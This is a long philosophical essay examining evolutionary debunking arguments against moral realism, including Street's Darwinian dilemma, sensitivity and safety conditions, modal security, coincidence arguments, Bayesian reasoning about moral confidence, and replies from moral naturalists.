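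A realist who thinks the judgement behind our bias against outsiders is false can't say that people make it because it is true. He could say that selection tracked moral truth imperfectly and that something else produced the bias. But the best alternative explanation is the adaptive link account, and if it explains the bias, it is unclear why he needs a different explanation for parental love. Kin selection and reciprocity can account for both. The realist thinks parental love responds to a moral truth and the bias does not, yet selection seems to have favoured both for the same sort of reason.

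He might reply that the tracking account better explains why many people have come to reject the bias. Street thinks the adaptive link account can explain this too, because people can reject one evolved tendency on the basis of their other values. This shows only that both accounts are compatible with people rejecting the bias, not that their rejection of it had nothing to do with truth.

Street also asks why there are so many judgements that people could make but don't, such as that plants are more valuable than human beings. The adaptive link account suggests that making them would have been useless or harmful to reproduction. Defenders of the tracking account can answer that people don't make them because they are false. But if bias against outsiders is widespread and also rests on a false judgement, falsehood alone doesn't explain why a judgement is rare.

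### Is the adaptive link account really simpler?

A theory can be simple because it assumes fewer things exist, or because it explains more with a single account. Long (2025), in *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, uses this distinction to defend realists. Besides moral judgements, people make epistemic judgements about what they have reason to believe, such as that smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire. Some antirealists give an adaptive link account of moral judgements and a tracking account of epistemic ones. A realist can give a tracking account of both, which is more unified but assumes independent moral truths exist. Long says philosophers don't agree on how to weigh one kind of simplicity against the other.

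Street can avoid this objection by giving an adaptive link account of both kinds of judgement, which Long concedes would be the simplest theory. In 2006 she already believed that her dilemma could be extended to realism about epistemic reasons. According to *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015), she argued in 2009 that there are no attitude-independent truths about such reasons.

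The unity of the realist's account does not help it much, even against an antirealist with a mixed theory. We accept that our ancestors tracked fires because we know how fires affected them. Saying that they also tracked moral truths does not explain how those truths affected anyone.

*Applications in Metaethics* raises a different objection, that the adaptive link account looks simple only because it is incomplete. Street assumes that people are motivated to do what they judge they have reason to do. But a judgement could motivate someone too weakly to affect their behaviour, and some judgements, such as "I'm permitted to do this but not required to", don't seem to come with any particular motivation. It is also unclear why we evolved to make judgements at all if the motivations alone would have produced the same behaviour. Street's suggestion that judgements are much more flexible than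 reflexes may be right, but it does not explain why a flexible creature couldn't have managed with desires alone.

These objections show that a full explanation would be more complicated than Street's sketch, but it might not have to include independent moral truths, so the realist still needs a reason to add them.

Step 5 has a more serious gap. According to the same handout, Street uses "tracking account" in two senses. The broad sense is only that evolution pushed our judgements towards the independent truth, while the narrow sense adds that it did so because making true judgements helped our ancestors. Her scientific objections apply to the narrow version, but a realist who asserts a relation is committed only to the broad one. Evolution may have pushed us towards the truth for some other reason. Third-factor explanations, which connect both our judgements and the moral truth to something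 else, are attempts to supply such a reason.

### Moral insight as a by-product

A realist might instead build on the idea that morality is a by-product of evolution. Selection did not favour our ancestors for their ability to do astrophysics, and it need not have favoured them for an ability to discover moral truths. The realist could then explain how we came to have that ability without claiming that moral knowledge helped our ancestors reproduce.

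Street replies by asking how the original ability, which she calls capacity C, was related to moral truth. If the two were unrelated, it would be an astonishing fluke that capacity C gave us a way to discover moral truths. She thinks discovering them would require a sophisticated capacity specially attuned to them, and that such a capacity is no more likely than the human eye to be an accidental by-product.

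If capacity C was related to moral truth, it presumably included some basic ability to grasp moral truths, and the realist has to explain where that ability came from. Street allows that it could have begun by accident, as the first rudiments of the eye may have, and that selection could then have improved it. But this explanation relies on selection for grasping moral truths, so it is another version of the tracking account. Astrophysics doesn't have this problem, because it extends our ability to observe and model our physical surroundings, and we know why getting those right was useful.

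FitzPatrick thinks Street exaggerates how much luck the by-product reply requires. We seem able to reason about metaphysics even though selection never favoured a special capacity for it, and he thinks moral reasoning requires no more luck than that. If we discover moral truths by applying our general intelligence to moral questions, we don't need a specialised moral organ, so the comparison with the eye is misleading.

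This is a good answer to Street's point about specialisation, but general intelligence needs premises to reason from. We can reason that if all suffering is bad, then the suffering of strangers is bad, but we can't learn from logic alone that all suffering is bad. Astrophysicists get their premises from observation, and a realist who uses the by-product reply has to say where our moral premises come from. McKay asked the same question about autonomous reflection.

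### What follows if the argument is sound

Street presents the dilemma as an argument for antirealism, but *Applications in Metaethics* points out that it supports only the weaker conclusion that either antirealism is true or we should be sceptics about value. Someone could accept every step of the argument and remain a realist if she also accepted that our evaluative judgements are mostly wrong or that we have no reason to trust them. Joyce's argument leads towards this kind of scepticism.

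Street's argument for antirealism therefore also needs the premise that we are not hopelessly mistaken about value. She calls the sceptical conclusion "implausible" and "far-fetched", and most people would agree. They are surer that it is bad to break a leg than they are of any theory about what makes it bad. If realism and evolution together imply that we can't know that breaking a leg is bad, and we do know it, then we have to reject realism, but the dilemma itself does not establish that we know it.

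Street needs this extra premise even after rejecting realism. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, points out that two different kinds of view count as antirealist on her definition. On the first, which includes her constructivism, evaluative attitudes at least partly determine what is right and what we have reason to do. On the second, nihilism, nothing is right or wrong and nobody has a reason to do anything. Nihilists can agree with Street that there are no independent truths about value, so she can't rule out their view with the dilemma alone.

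Antirealism also implies, implausibly, that a tormentor with perfectly coherent values may be making no mistake. Street recognises that this counts against her view, but argues in a separate article that it is less counterintuitive than it seems. Realists who still find it incredible may think it more likely that a step in the Darwinian dilemma is mistaken.

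## Why would an evolutionary origin make a moral belief unjustified?

A realist may doubt the debunkers' inference from what caused a belief to whether it is justified. Every belief has causes, so debunkers need a principle for identifying which causes undermine justification. They have relied on several, with different results.

Some philosophers doubt that events in the distant evolutionary past could ever affect whether a belief is justified today. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, answers them with an invented case. The Transarcturians are aliens much like us, except that they keep out of large areas of their planet. When one of them approaches such an area, she feels that she ought to go no further, and her only explanation is that it is forbidden. Visitors from Earth find lead underground and infer that these areas once held radioactive thorium, which has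 since decayed. They infer that the thorium caused mutations in eggs and sperm, so selection favoured a tendency to stay away. Koon thinks that once the Transarcturians hear this, they are no longer justified in believing that they ought to keep out.

That seems right, so at least some evolutionary explanations can undermine a belief. A good principle should explain why this one does, and whether an evolutionary explanation would also undermine a belief such as the belief that parents ought to care for their children.

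### Beliefs explained without moral facts

Harman's challenge was that we can explain your reaction to the burning cat without supposing that the act is really wrong. Joyce draws a conclusion about justification from a similar thought. Applied to parental care, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection gave human beings moral concepts because thinking in moral terms made them cooperate.
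2. This history can completely explain why people believe that parents ought to care for their children, without assuming that they ought to.
3. We have no other evidence that they ought to.
4. So we should suspend judgement until we find some.

Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, states the principle behind this. Suppose we know some facts that completely explain a phenomenon without presupposing X or making X likely, and our only reason to believe in X is that it might explain the phenomenon. Then we should not believe in X. Here the phenomenon is our belief that parents ought to care for their children, and X is the moral fact that they ought to do so.

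Bogardus thinks the realist can deny that our only reason to believe in moral facts is that they would explain our moral judgements. You believe you are in pain because you feel it, not because pain best explains your judgements about pain. Similarly, the realist can say that it just seems obvious that parents have duties to their children, and that we don't infer these duties to explain our moral beliefs.

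But it seems just as obvious to the Transarcturians that they ought to keep out, and the thorium explanation is a reason to distrust that impression. If seeming obvious were enough to justify a belief, they could ignore what the visitors told them.

A debunking argument must still include the condition that we have no other reasons for the belief. Bogardus imagines a wizard who gives you visual hallucinations that sometimes happen to match the world. You can completely explain why you seem to see an apple without supposing that there is one. But if you can also feel and taste the apple, and the wizard can't affect those senses, you should believe it is there. The dispute is therefore about whether the evolutionary explanation undermines all our evidence for moral claims.

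Another difficulty is that two complete explanations of the same thing need not compete. In *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*, Bhogal imagines watching someone put five dollars into a vending machine and receive a candy bar and three dollars in change. You conclude that the bar cost two dollars. A demon then gives you a full description of every particle in the machine and the customer, along with the laws of physics. This completely explains what you saw, and you couldn't work out the price from it, but you should still believe that the bar cost two dollars. The physical and economic explanations are both correct, and a moral naturalist can say the same about biological and moral explanations. Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman that moral facts do explain some of what we observe.

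Selection may also fail to explain anyone's belief in the way the argument requires. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. All the children in a classroom can read at Grade Three level because the school admits only children who can. This explains why the class contains no weaker readers, but not how any particular child learned to read. Similarly, selection may explain why the world is full of people who think parents ought to care for their children, without explaining why you think so. The belief pill, by contrast, explains why you in particular believe that Napoleon lost.

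A debunker can reply by adding an account of individual development. On this account, you inherited a tendency to care about children, your upbringing shaped it, and neither process depended on any moral fact. This may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Your parents may also have taught you something they had good reason to believe.

### Would we believe it even if it were false?

Joyce's pill gives you a true belief about Waterloo, but you would have held the same belief if Napoleon had won. Epistemologists call such a belief insensitive. In Bogardus's definition, a person's belief that *p*, formed by a method M, is sensitive if and only if she would not believe *p* by M if *p* were false. If a working thermometer leads you to believe that your office is at 70 degrees, your belief is sensitive, because the thermometer would have shown a different reading at another temperature.

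The belief that parents have a duty to care for their children seems to fail this test. On Street's adaptive link account, selection would have favoured parents who felt bound to care for their children even if they had no such duty, so we would hold the belief anyway.

Many realists reply that basic moral truths are necessary. They think there could not be a world with the same natural facts as ours in which parents had no such duty. On the usual theory, a sentence of the form "if *p* were false, *q* would be true" is automatically true when *p* could not have been false. So "if parents had no such duty, we would not believe they had one" is true, and our belief is sensitive.

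This is too easy. Suppose someone believes a mathematical theorem only because a coin landed heads. The theorem could not have been false, so her belief is sensitive, but it is plainly unjustified. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, defends realism but agrees that its defenders must say more, since people can believe necessary truths for the wrong reasons. He adds that most moral beliefs are about contingent matters, such as whether your neighbour wronged his children last week.

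Debunkers can try to restore the test by asking what we would believe if moral truths were different in some way we can imagine, even if that difference is not really possible. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane formulates the challenge this way. Bogardus thinks we can reason about impossible suppositions. For example, if you were the number two, you would be even, not odd. Shafer-Landau suspects that some of the required suppositions make no sense, because rules that celebrated cruelty for its own sake would not be moral rules at all. Even if he is right about cruelty, we can easily imagine that parents have no special duty to their children and that the whole community owes children care equally.

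A more serious problem is that sensitivity may not be necessary for knowledge. Bogardus uses an example from Roger White. A jury has fingerprints, eyewitnesses and DNA evidence showing that the defendant is guilty. The jurors can reasonably reject an elaborate theory that someone planted all of it. But if that theory were true, they would have the same evidence and still reject it, so their belief that nobody planted the evidence is insensitive even though it is well justified.

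Shafer-Landau also objects to Joyce's argument because he reads Joyce as requiring us to suspend judgement about any belief that *might*, for all we know, have an insensitive origin. This would undermine almost everything we believe, since we can't rule out that a demon is deceiving us. But in the passage that *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* quotes, you discover "beyond any shred of doubt" that your own belief came from a pill, not merely that such pills exist. This version does not lead to general scepticism, but it requires strong evidence that our moral beliefs actually have an insensitive origin, and the evidence for Joyce's evolutionary hypothesis is weak.

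### Could we easily have been wrong?

Other debunkers seem to rely on a different condition, safety. Bogardus defines a belief that *p*, formed by a method M, as safe if and only if *p* would be true if the person were to believe it by M. Safety requires that the person could not easily have believed *p* when it was false, whereas sensitivity requires that they would not believe *p* if it were false.

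If parents necessarily have a duty to care for their children, nobody could have believed this falsely, so the belief counts as safe. But believing a theorem because of a coin toss would count as safe for the same reason, so this test is again too easy to pass. The problem seems to be that the coin could have landed tails and led the person to deny the theorem. We should therefore also ask whether the same method could easily have led us to *other* beliefs that were false.

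Ruse and Wilson raised this worry in 1985 by imagining that we had evolved like termites, which live in the dark and eat their dead. We would then find it moral to eat the dead and disgusting to bury them. By our present standards, our way of forming moral beliefs would have misled us.

Bogardus denies that the possibility of a different evolutionary history makes our actual moral beliefs unsafe. Suppose you drive home over a sturdy bridge, unaware that teenagers tried to blow it up that morning and failed because their matches were wet. The bridge could easily have been dangerous, but it was safe when you crossed it. Similarly, a different evolutionary history might have given us an unreliable moral faculty, but it doesn't follow that the one we have is unreliable.

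Selection may even make some beliefs safer. Human infants die without care, and mammals were feeding their young long before humans existed. If this long history of parental care is why we believe that parents ought to care for their children, we could not easily have believed otherwise. So if the belief is true, the debunker's own explanation suggests that we were unlikely to miss the truth.

Clarke-Doane turned these observations into a general defence of realism. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2019) examines the latest form of his principle, that any evidence undermining our belief that *p* gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or to doubt that it is safe. The principle covers only undercutting evidence, because evidence that a belief is false can count against it directly. Earlier versions applied to whole classes of beliefs instead of single ones, and the 2015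 version also covered every kind of defeater.

Applied to parental care, the defence goes like this:

1. Evidence about evolution undermines the belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe.
2. The duty is a necessary truth, so the belief is sensitive.
3. We could not easily have believed otherwise, so the belief is safe.
4. Evolution gives us no reason to doubt either claim, so it does not undermine the belief.

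The first step is controversial. *Debunking epistemic achievement and undermining defeat* (2022) argues that Modal Security is false if knowledge is a virtuous achievement, roughly a success due to the believer's own ability. You could then lose your justification by learning that your success had nothing to do with your ability, even if you had no reason to think you could easily have been wrong.

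In a variation on Joyce's pill, a factory makes only one kind of pill, which causes belief in a certain theorem, and could not easily have made any other. You discover that you believe the theorem only because you took the pill. If the theorem is true, your belief is both sensitive and safe, but you should clearly become less confident in it. A defender of Modal Security can answer that the discovery does give you reason to doubt that your belief is safe, since for all you know the factory chose a falsehood.

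This answer saves the principle, but it also helps the debunker. She can say that, for all we know, selection settled on a moral falsehood. The second and third steps of the defence rule this out only if we assume that parents really have the duty. Bhogal notes that Clarke-Doane likewise assumes our moral beliefs are true when he argues that they are safe and sensitive. Realists and debunkers disagree about whether we can rely on that assumption while asking if evolution has undermined it.

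### Raised like hive-bees

In Darwin's example, people who grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees would approve of sisters killing their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of stopping them. These people would reject our belief about what parents owe their children, and would presumably be as sure of their view as we are of ours.

Parra Leal (2021), in *Two versions of the evolutionary debunking arguments*, distinguishes Joyce's argument, about the function of morality, from Street's, about its contingency. The hive-bee example illustrates contingency and raises the question of why we should trust the beliefs our history happened to produce, when another history would have produced different ones.

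A belief's contingency alone is not a good reason to doubt it. Bogardus imagines that you are an old friend of Copernicus in 1515. Copernicus has told you in private that the Earth goes round the Sun, and he has good data to support it. If you had grown up elsewhere, you would have trusted other experts and believed the opposite. But given what Copernicus has told you, it is no accident that your belief is true, even though you met him by chance.

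Bogardus thinks one worry about contingency survives, which he calls the Argument from Symmetry:

1. Selection shaped our moral faculty to produce useful beliefs, not true ones.
2. If we had evolved differently, the same method could have given us moral beliefs incompatible with those we hold.
3. It is unclear whether we are better placed to judge moral questions than the people we would then have been.
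4. So our moral beliefs do not amount to knowledge.

Bogardus compares us to someone whose thermometer reads 70 degrees while a friend's reads 80. If she has no independent reason to trust her thermometer, she can't prefer it just because it is hers. He thinks the same is true if her own thermometer could easily have read 80 at the same temperature. By analogy, we can't trust our moral faculty over the one the bee-like people would have had just because we ended up with it.

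This argument avoids the difficulty about necessary truths because the bee-like people disagree with us about the same moral facts, so we don't need to imagine those facts being different.

Bogardus thinks this challenge threatens only people who hold that all our moral judgements depend on feelings, intuitions or other mental states that an evolved faculty produces. Rationalists, in his sense, believe that we can also grasp some moral truths directly. They can say that we are better placed than the bee-like people because we see that parents ought to care for their children and the bee-like people fail to see it. But the bee-like people might claim to see just as directly that killing daughters is right, so rationalists have to explain how we know that our apparent insight is real and theirs is not. Bogardus admits that an ability to grasp moral truths directly would be surprising if naturalism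 were true. He concludes that naturalists must give up naturalism, give up moral realism or accept a rationalism that fits badly with their worldview.

Naturalists can also reply that moral truth depends partly on what a creature needs. Bogardus himself says that a farmer would give different advice to her chickens and to her bees without telling either a falsehood. Similarly, the naturalist can say that people who lived like bees would have different duties from ours, and that each group would be right about its own. She would then have to accept that killing one's daughters could be right for some possible people, and defend her account of what makes it right.

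The argument also depends on how easily our moral beliefs could have been different. Bogardus accepts that a possible disagreement matters less the more remote the possibility is. People like hive-bees are a very remote possibility, and many of the creatures we could more easily have become would still have had helpless infants. The argument therefore seems weaker against the belief about parents than against beliefs people actually disagree about, such as how much we owe to strangers.

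### A match that nobody has explained

As Hopster (2019) explains in *Striking coincidences*, Street's later formulation begins with two ways of thinking about ourselves. When we decide what to do, we assume that our judgements about what is worthwhile are mostly true. When we study ourselves as part of nature, we regard the same judgements as effects of selection, upbringing and other causes. If both views are correct, those causes have led us to mostly true judgements, and what Street calls the practical/theoretical puzzle is to explain why. She can raise this puzzle without asking what we would have believed in other circumstances.

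The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was willing to call the match between our moral beliefs and the moral truth luck. Street compares him to someone who claims to have won a lottery merely because he bought a ticket. We can see that his claim is unreasonable without knowing the winning number. In a similar example from Shafer-Landau, a man tells you how many fish there are in the oceans, and you learn that he took the figure from the American trade deficit. You can tell that he doesn't know how many fish there are, even though you don't know yourself.

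How unlikely a match would be depends on which alternatives we count. Street includes value systems on which the most important thing in life is counting blades of grass or clasping one's hands. Hopster thinks a realist can object to this list. FitzPatrick argues that nobody can make sense of such activities as ultimate values, and the philosopher Micah Lott argues that only ways of living that make sense for creatures like us are candidates for the truth about human values. But Hopster argues that a realist can't exclude the strange alternatives just by calling them strange. She needs a theory that explains why they are not real candidates and why causes led us to the ones that remain. Such a theory would begin to explain the match, so she would no longer be attributing it to luck.

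Reducing the number of alternatives may not reduce the luck by much. Suppose there are only three serious views about parental duty: parents owe their children special care, the whole community owes it equally, or nobody owes it. Someone picking at random would have a one in three chance of being right, but only a one in 59,049 chance of being right about all of ten independent moral questions like this. Moral questions are not independent, and a realist needs us to be right only about most of them, but she would still need to explain our success.

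Shafer-Landau objects that our beliefs about our surroundings are also a tiny fraction of those we could have had, yet hardly anyone concludes that we can't trust our eyes, so the number of alternatives is not enough to undermine a belief. But we can explain why our eyes are reliable, and Street argues that realists have no comparable explanation for morality.

Bhogal develops this complaint into an argument about coincidence that doesn't use the concepts of justification, safety or sensitivity. If realism is true, the match between our moral beliefs and the moral truth is a big coincidence. We have reason to reject theories that imply big coincidences. So we have reason to reject either realism or the claim that our beliefs match the truth.

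His main support comes from cosmology. Faint radiation left over from the early universe has almost exactly the same temperature in every direction, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. According to one version of the Big Bang theory, some of the regions this radiation comes from were always too far apart to affect one another, so their equal temperatures would be a coincidence. Physicists treated this as a powerful reason to reject that version, even though it explained the temperature of each region by the state of the universe just after the Big Bang, because it did not explain why the temperatures were the same.

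Bhogal thinks a match is coincidental when the best explanation of it merely repeats the explanations of its parts. By this standard, it was not a coincidence that more boys than girls were born in London in 82 successive years. Boys die more often in infancy, and selection tends to even out the sexes by adulthood, which explains the surplus better than a birth-by-birth account does. Kin selection may explain why we believe parents have a duty to care for their children, and the children's needs may explain why parents have that duty. Bhogal denies that combining these explanations explains why the belief is *true*. Many realists dispute this by appealing to something that the belief and the duty have in common.

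Bhogal's argument also bears on Clarke-Doane's defence. Suppose two fair coins always land the same way because the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe made every toss inevitable. The match could not have failed given those laws and that initial state, but it would still be a coincidence. Bhogal argues that safety and sensitivity similarly fail to solve the problem, because they ensure that our beliefs would go on matching the truth without explaining why they match it in the first place.

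He only sketches this reply, and the comparison is imperfect. The universe could have begun differently, but a realist may think that basic moral truths could not have been different. Even then, our believing them would need an explanation. Bhogal's conclusion is also weaker than Joyce's. An unexplained coincidence counts against a theory, but a realist may accept it if every rival theory has worse problems.

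### How much confidence should remain?

A simple calculation using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising confidence in the light of evidence, shows what the debunker's explanation could do to a belief. Let *p* be the claim that parents ought to care for their children, and let the evidence be that we find *p* obvious. The rule is:

odds on *p* after the evidence = odds on *p* before the evidence × likelihood ratio

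The likelihood ratio is the probability that we would find *p* obvious if it is true, divided by the probability that we would find it obvious if it is false. Suppose we start with even odds that *p* is true. The numbers in the table are invented.

| How obviousness is related to truth | Probability of finding *p* obvious if it is true | Probability of finding *p* obvious if it is false | Ratio | Confidence in *p* |
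|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good guide | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Partial tracking | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| No connection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |

If we treat obviousness as a good guide to truth and then learn that we would find *p* obvious whether or not it were true, our confidence in *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.5. It does not fall to zero, because we have lost our evidence for *p* without gaining any against it.

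If evolved moral intuitions track the truth even partially, they still give some support to moral beliefs, and several weak pieces of evidence can add up. Three independent intuitions that each favour *p* by 2 to 1 together favour it by 8 to 1, which would raise our confidence from 0.5 to 0.89. But three intuitions that come from the same evolved tendency are not independent, so together they may count for little more than one.

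The same method helps with Isserow's problem, that we don't know what kind of evolutionary history we have. Suppose we think it equally likely that obviousness is a good guide to the truth and that it has no connection with it. The probability of finding *p* obvious is then 0.9 if *p* is true and 0.5 if *p* is false (the average of 0.1 and 0.9). The ratio is 1.8 to 1, and our confidence in *p* is about 0.64. On these numbers, not knowing our history should make us much less confident, but should not make us suspend judgement completely.

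The result also depends on how confident we were in *p* to begin with. Shafer-Landau mentions this as a problem for debunkers, since they have to assume something about how probable moral claims are before they can say how probable they remain. A ratio of 1 leaves our confidence in *p* unchanged, so it stays at 0.9 if it was 0.9 before we considered whether *p* was obvious, and at one in three if we started with three equally likely views about parental duty.

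Koon thinks that our moral beliefs lose their justification if the balance of *independent* evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, and independent evidence can't come from the moral sense itself. So a realist couldn't start at 0.9 just because *p* strikes her as true. This also explains the case of the Transarcturians, whose only evidence that the visitors are wrong is their own sense of what is forbidden. But Koon has to show that our moral sense is probably unreliable, and its having been selected for some other purpose may only leave us without evidence that it *is* reliable.

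We can reasonably give a probability of 0.5 to a claim that is either necessarily true or necessarily false, because these probabilities measure how confident we should be, not how often the claim would be true in different possible worlds. If you haven't calculated the billionth digit of pi, you should be about 10 per cent confident that it is a 7, although the digit could not have been different. Probability theory requires certainty about everything that logic can prove, so mathematical examples don't strictly fit the theory. Most moral principles are more like the claim that water is H₂O, which people could reasonably doubt before chemists had analysed water, even if water could not have been anything else.

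To test whether our belief in a parental duty is sensitive, we ask what we would have believed if parents had lacked a duty that they necessarily have. For the likelihood ratio, we instead ask how likely it is that we would find the duty obvious if it turns out that parents have never had it. Someone who isn't certain of the duty can sensibly ask this even if the duty is a necessary truth.

To answer, she needs a view about how moral facts relate to our feelings. If moral facts cause nothing, mammals would have evolved the same way even if parents had no duty to their children. The ratio then stays at 1 unless something else connects the duty with our belief in it. If the duty consists in natural facts about what children need, those facts could have affected how our ancestors felt about their children, and the ratio could be higher. But she would also have to consider that the duty might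 consist in different natural facts, or in none, in which case our ancestors would have felt the same.

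## Does the dilemma reach realists who identify moral facts with natural facts?

Moral naturalists answer the Darwinian dilemma by arguing that if moral facts are natural facts with effects, selection could have made our ancestors good at noticing them.

### Noticing wrongs as we notice fires

Suppose, purely for illustration, that wronging a child consists in leaving it cold, hungry or frightened when you could easily do otherwise. The naturalist can then argue:

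1. Treatment of this kind damages children, whatever anyone thinks of it.
2. Parents who noticed it and felt moved to stop it had more children who survived.
3. So selection favoured parents who noticed it.
4. For a child to be wronged just is for it to receive treatment of this kind.
5. So selection favoured parents who noticed when a child was wronged.

Apart from step 4, this is ordinary biology. Street agrees that if evaluative facts were identical with everyday natural facts, there would presumably be a good evolutionary explanation of our ability to track them. The reply also avoids her objections to the tracking account. The adaptive link account already includes hungry children and parents who can detect their hunger, so the naturalist posits nothing new, and it is clear why noticing hunger was useful. Even some debunkers, including Dustin Locke and Matt Lutz, agree with Baker-Hytch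 that naturalists are the less obvious target.

Step 4 is what Street calls a natural-normative identity, a claim that a moral property is the same as some natural property. The difference in meaning between "wronged" and "left hungry" doesn't show that this claim is false. Copp (2012) points out in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism* that two descriptions can pick out the same property without this being obvious. For example, a collection with 796 members has 12,231 minus 11,435 members, though most people would need to do the subtraction to see it. Copp also borrows Nicholas Sturgeon's comparison with biology. No list of purely physical claims logically implies a biological one, but nobody concludes from this that biological facts aren't natural.

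These comparisons show that a moral property could be a natural one. They don't give us a reason to accept any particular identity.

### Do moral facts explain anything?

The naturalist also needs moral facts to have effects. Harman questioned whether they do, using his example of the burning cat. Sturgeon replied that moral facts help to explain what people do and what they believe.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) quote his test for whether an assumption is relevant to explaining a fact. If the assumption is completely irrelevant, the fact would still have obtained had the assumption been false, and we could have explained it just as well. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews, so his depravity is relevant to explaining why he did. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) includes a less familiar example.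 Midshipman Woodworth was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group of settlers trapped in the Sierra Nevada, but he failed. The historian Bernard DeVoto explained the failure by saying that Woodworth was simply no good.

The case of the burning cat passes the same test. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that Sturgeon thinks the children's act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. To imagine that it isn't wrong, we have to imagine the children doing something else, such as petting the cat, in which case we would not have thought it wrong.

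Harman can answer that Hitler's beliefs and desires fully explain what he did, so his depravity adds nothing to the explanation. To test whether depravity matters, we should imagine Hitler with the same psychology but without the depravity. A naturalist will say that we can't do this, because being depraved consists in having a psychology like Hitler's. It would be like keeping all the molecules in a glass of water and removing the water.

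Leiter (2001) thinks this debate is about the wrong question. Realists want to infer that moral facts exist because we need them to explain our experience, so moral facts must figure in the *best* explanation of the world, not just be relevant to some explanation. Expressivists can also accept that Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was depraved. Sinclair interprets such claims as *programme explanations*, which cite a property that ensures some cause or other was present. For example, a vase broke because it was fragile, although its molecular bonds caused the break. He concludes that moral explanations can't settle the dispute between expressivists and their rivals.

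Sturgeon's test also has a weakness that matters more for debunking. Someone who admires ruthlessness towards outsiders, and thinks that Hitler had the virtue of strength, can say that if Hitler had lacked this virtue, he would not have ordered the exterminations. This claim passes the test as easily as Sturgeon's does. The test shows that Hitler's psychology had effects, which nobody disputes, but not whether that psychology was depraved or admirable.

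### Which naturalists are realists?

Before answering the naturalist, Street specifies which naturalists her argument is about. Suppose a naturalist says that being good is the same thing as meeting people's needs, whoever they are. Street asks what would have been good if our evaluative attitudes had been entirely different and had tracked what strengthens one's own group. If the naturalist answers that strengthening one's own group would have been good, he thinks our attitudes determine which natural facts are the evaluative ones, and Street counts him as an antirealist. A *genuinely realist* naturalist answers that meeting people's needs would still have been good and that we would have been wrong about what is good.

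Street's example of an antirealist naturalist is Peter Railton, who gave an account of a person's own good, as distinct from right and wrong. He proposed, roughly, that what is good for a person is whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If Ann, fully informed, would want herself to want a long life, then a long life is part of her good. If her attitudes change so much that she would no longer want this even with full information, a long life stops being part of her good. On a genuinely realist view, a long life could be good for Ann even if she would never care about it, however much she knew.

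A naturalist might try to keep N fixed as the good by *rigidifying*, which means taking "good" to refer to whatever our *actual* attitudes pick out. Since they pick out N, we can truly say that N would still have been good if we had come to care about M. But people who care about M can rigidify their own word "good" in the same way. When we say that the good is N and they say that it is M, both claims are true and they don't contradict each other. Street denies that this is genuine realism, because no independent standard makes one use of the word better than the other.

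| Kind of naturalism | What would be good if our attitudes had tracked M? | Are people who track M mistaken about the good? | Street's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes settle the identity | M | No | Antirealist |
| Rigidified | N, in our sense of "good" | No, they mean something else by "good" | Not genuinely realist |
| Genuinely realist | N | Yes | Open to the dilemma |

*Evolutionary Debunking, Realism and Anthropocentric Metasemantics* raises the objection that Street confuses what a word refers to with how it came to refer to it. Our attitudes may explain why we have a word for N, although N itself has nothing to do with them. The objection is modelled on the philosopher David Hilbert's theory of colour, which holds that colours are ways surfaces reflect light. Surfaces would reflect light in those ways even if nobody could see, and human eyes only determine which of these properties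 we have words for.

This is a fair point about independence. But animals whose eyes sort surfaces by other properties aren't wrong about colour. If moral words work the same way, people who care about M aren't wrong about the good, whereas most realists wanted to say that such people are mistaken.

Street's classification has another problem. Preference utilitarians believe that an act is right if it best serves everyone's preferences. Berker points out that this view is antirealist on Street's basic definition, because preferences are evaluative attitudes. Street also thinks that pleasure and pain are partly made up of evaluative attitudes, so most naturalists who base morality on pleasure and pain would count as antirealists too. That would leave her hardly any actual naturalists to argue against.

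Berker thinks Street avoids this by asking whether the link between rightness and preferences itself depends on anyone's attitudes. A utilitarian who says that serving preferences would be right even if everyone valued only obedience then counts as a realist. But on this test David Lewis and Bernard Williams, two of her standard examples of antirealists, no longer count as antirealists.

Railton seems to be in the same position, because he holds that Ann's good is what she would want herself to want, and he doesn't make the truth of this claim depend on her attitudes. Street anticipates this objection and replies that someone who identifies a person's good with facts about her attitudes can't also call it independent of those attitudes, just as someone who identifies water with H₂O can't call facts about water independent of facts about H₂O. Her reply seems right, but it applies equally to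 the preference utilitarian.

The label may not matter much, because Railton and the preference utilitarian both claim that an evaluative property is the same as a natural one, or at least depends on one, whatever people think about the matter. We can ask both of them how they know this.

### How do we find out which natural facts are moral?

Street asks this question of the genuinely realist naturalist, and her argument goes as follows:

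1. The naturalist says that being good is having some natural property, whatever anyone's attitudes are.
2. To find out which property it is, he has to rely on his existing evaluative judgements.
3. Selection has had an enormous influence on those judgements.
4. If that influence is unrelated to the truth about natural-normative identities, then for all he knows, his judgements track M although the good is N.
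5. If there is a relation, it can only be that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the identities.
6. But the adaptive link account is a better explanation of his judgements.

Naturalists accept step 2. Sturgeon and David Brink say we discover the identities by combining our best moral theory with our best theory of the rest of the world. For example, they begin with the judgement that Hitler was depraved, ask which features of his psychology made him so, and use further moral judgements to answer. As for step 5, Street says it is even harder to see how our ancestors could have benefited from knowing something as esoteric as a natural-normative identity than from knowing ordinary moral truths.

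The naturalist's original reply therefore answers only part of the challenge. Selection probably helped people notice when children were hungry, who belonged to their own group, and who was strong enough to be a threat. Our ancestors tracked all of these facts, so the naturalist can't tell which are moral by asking which ones selection helped us track.

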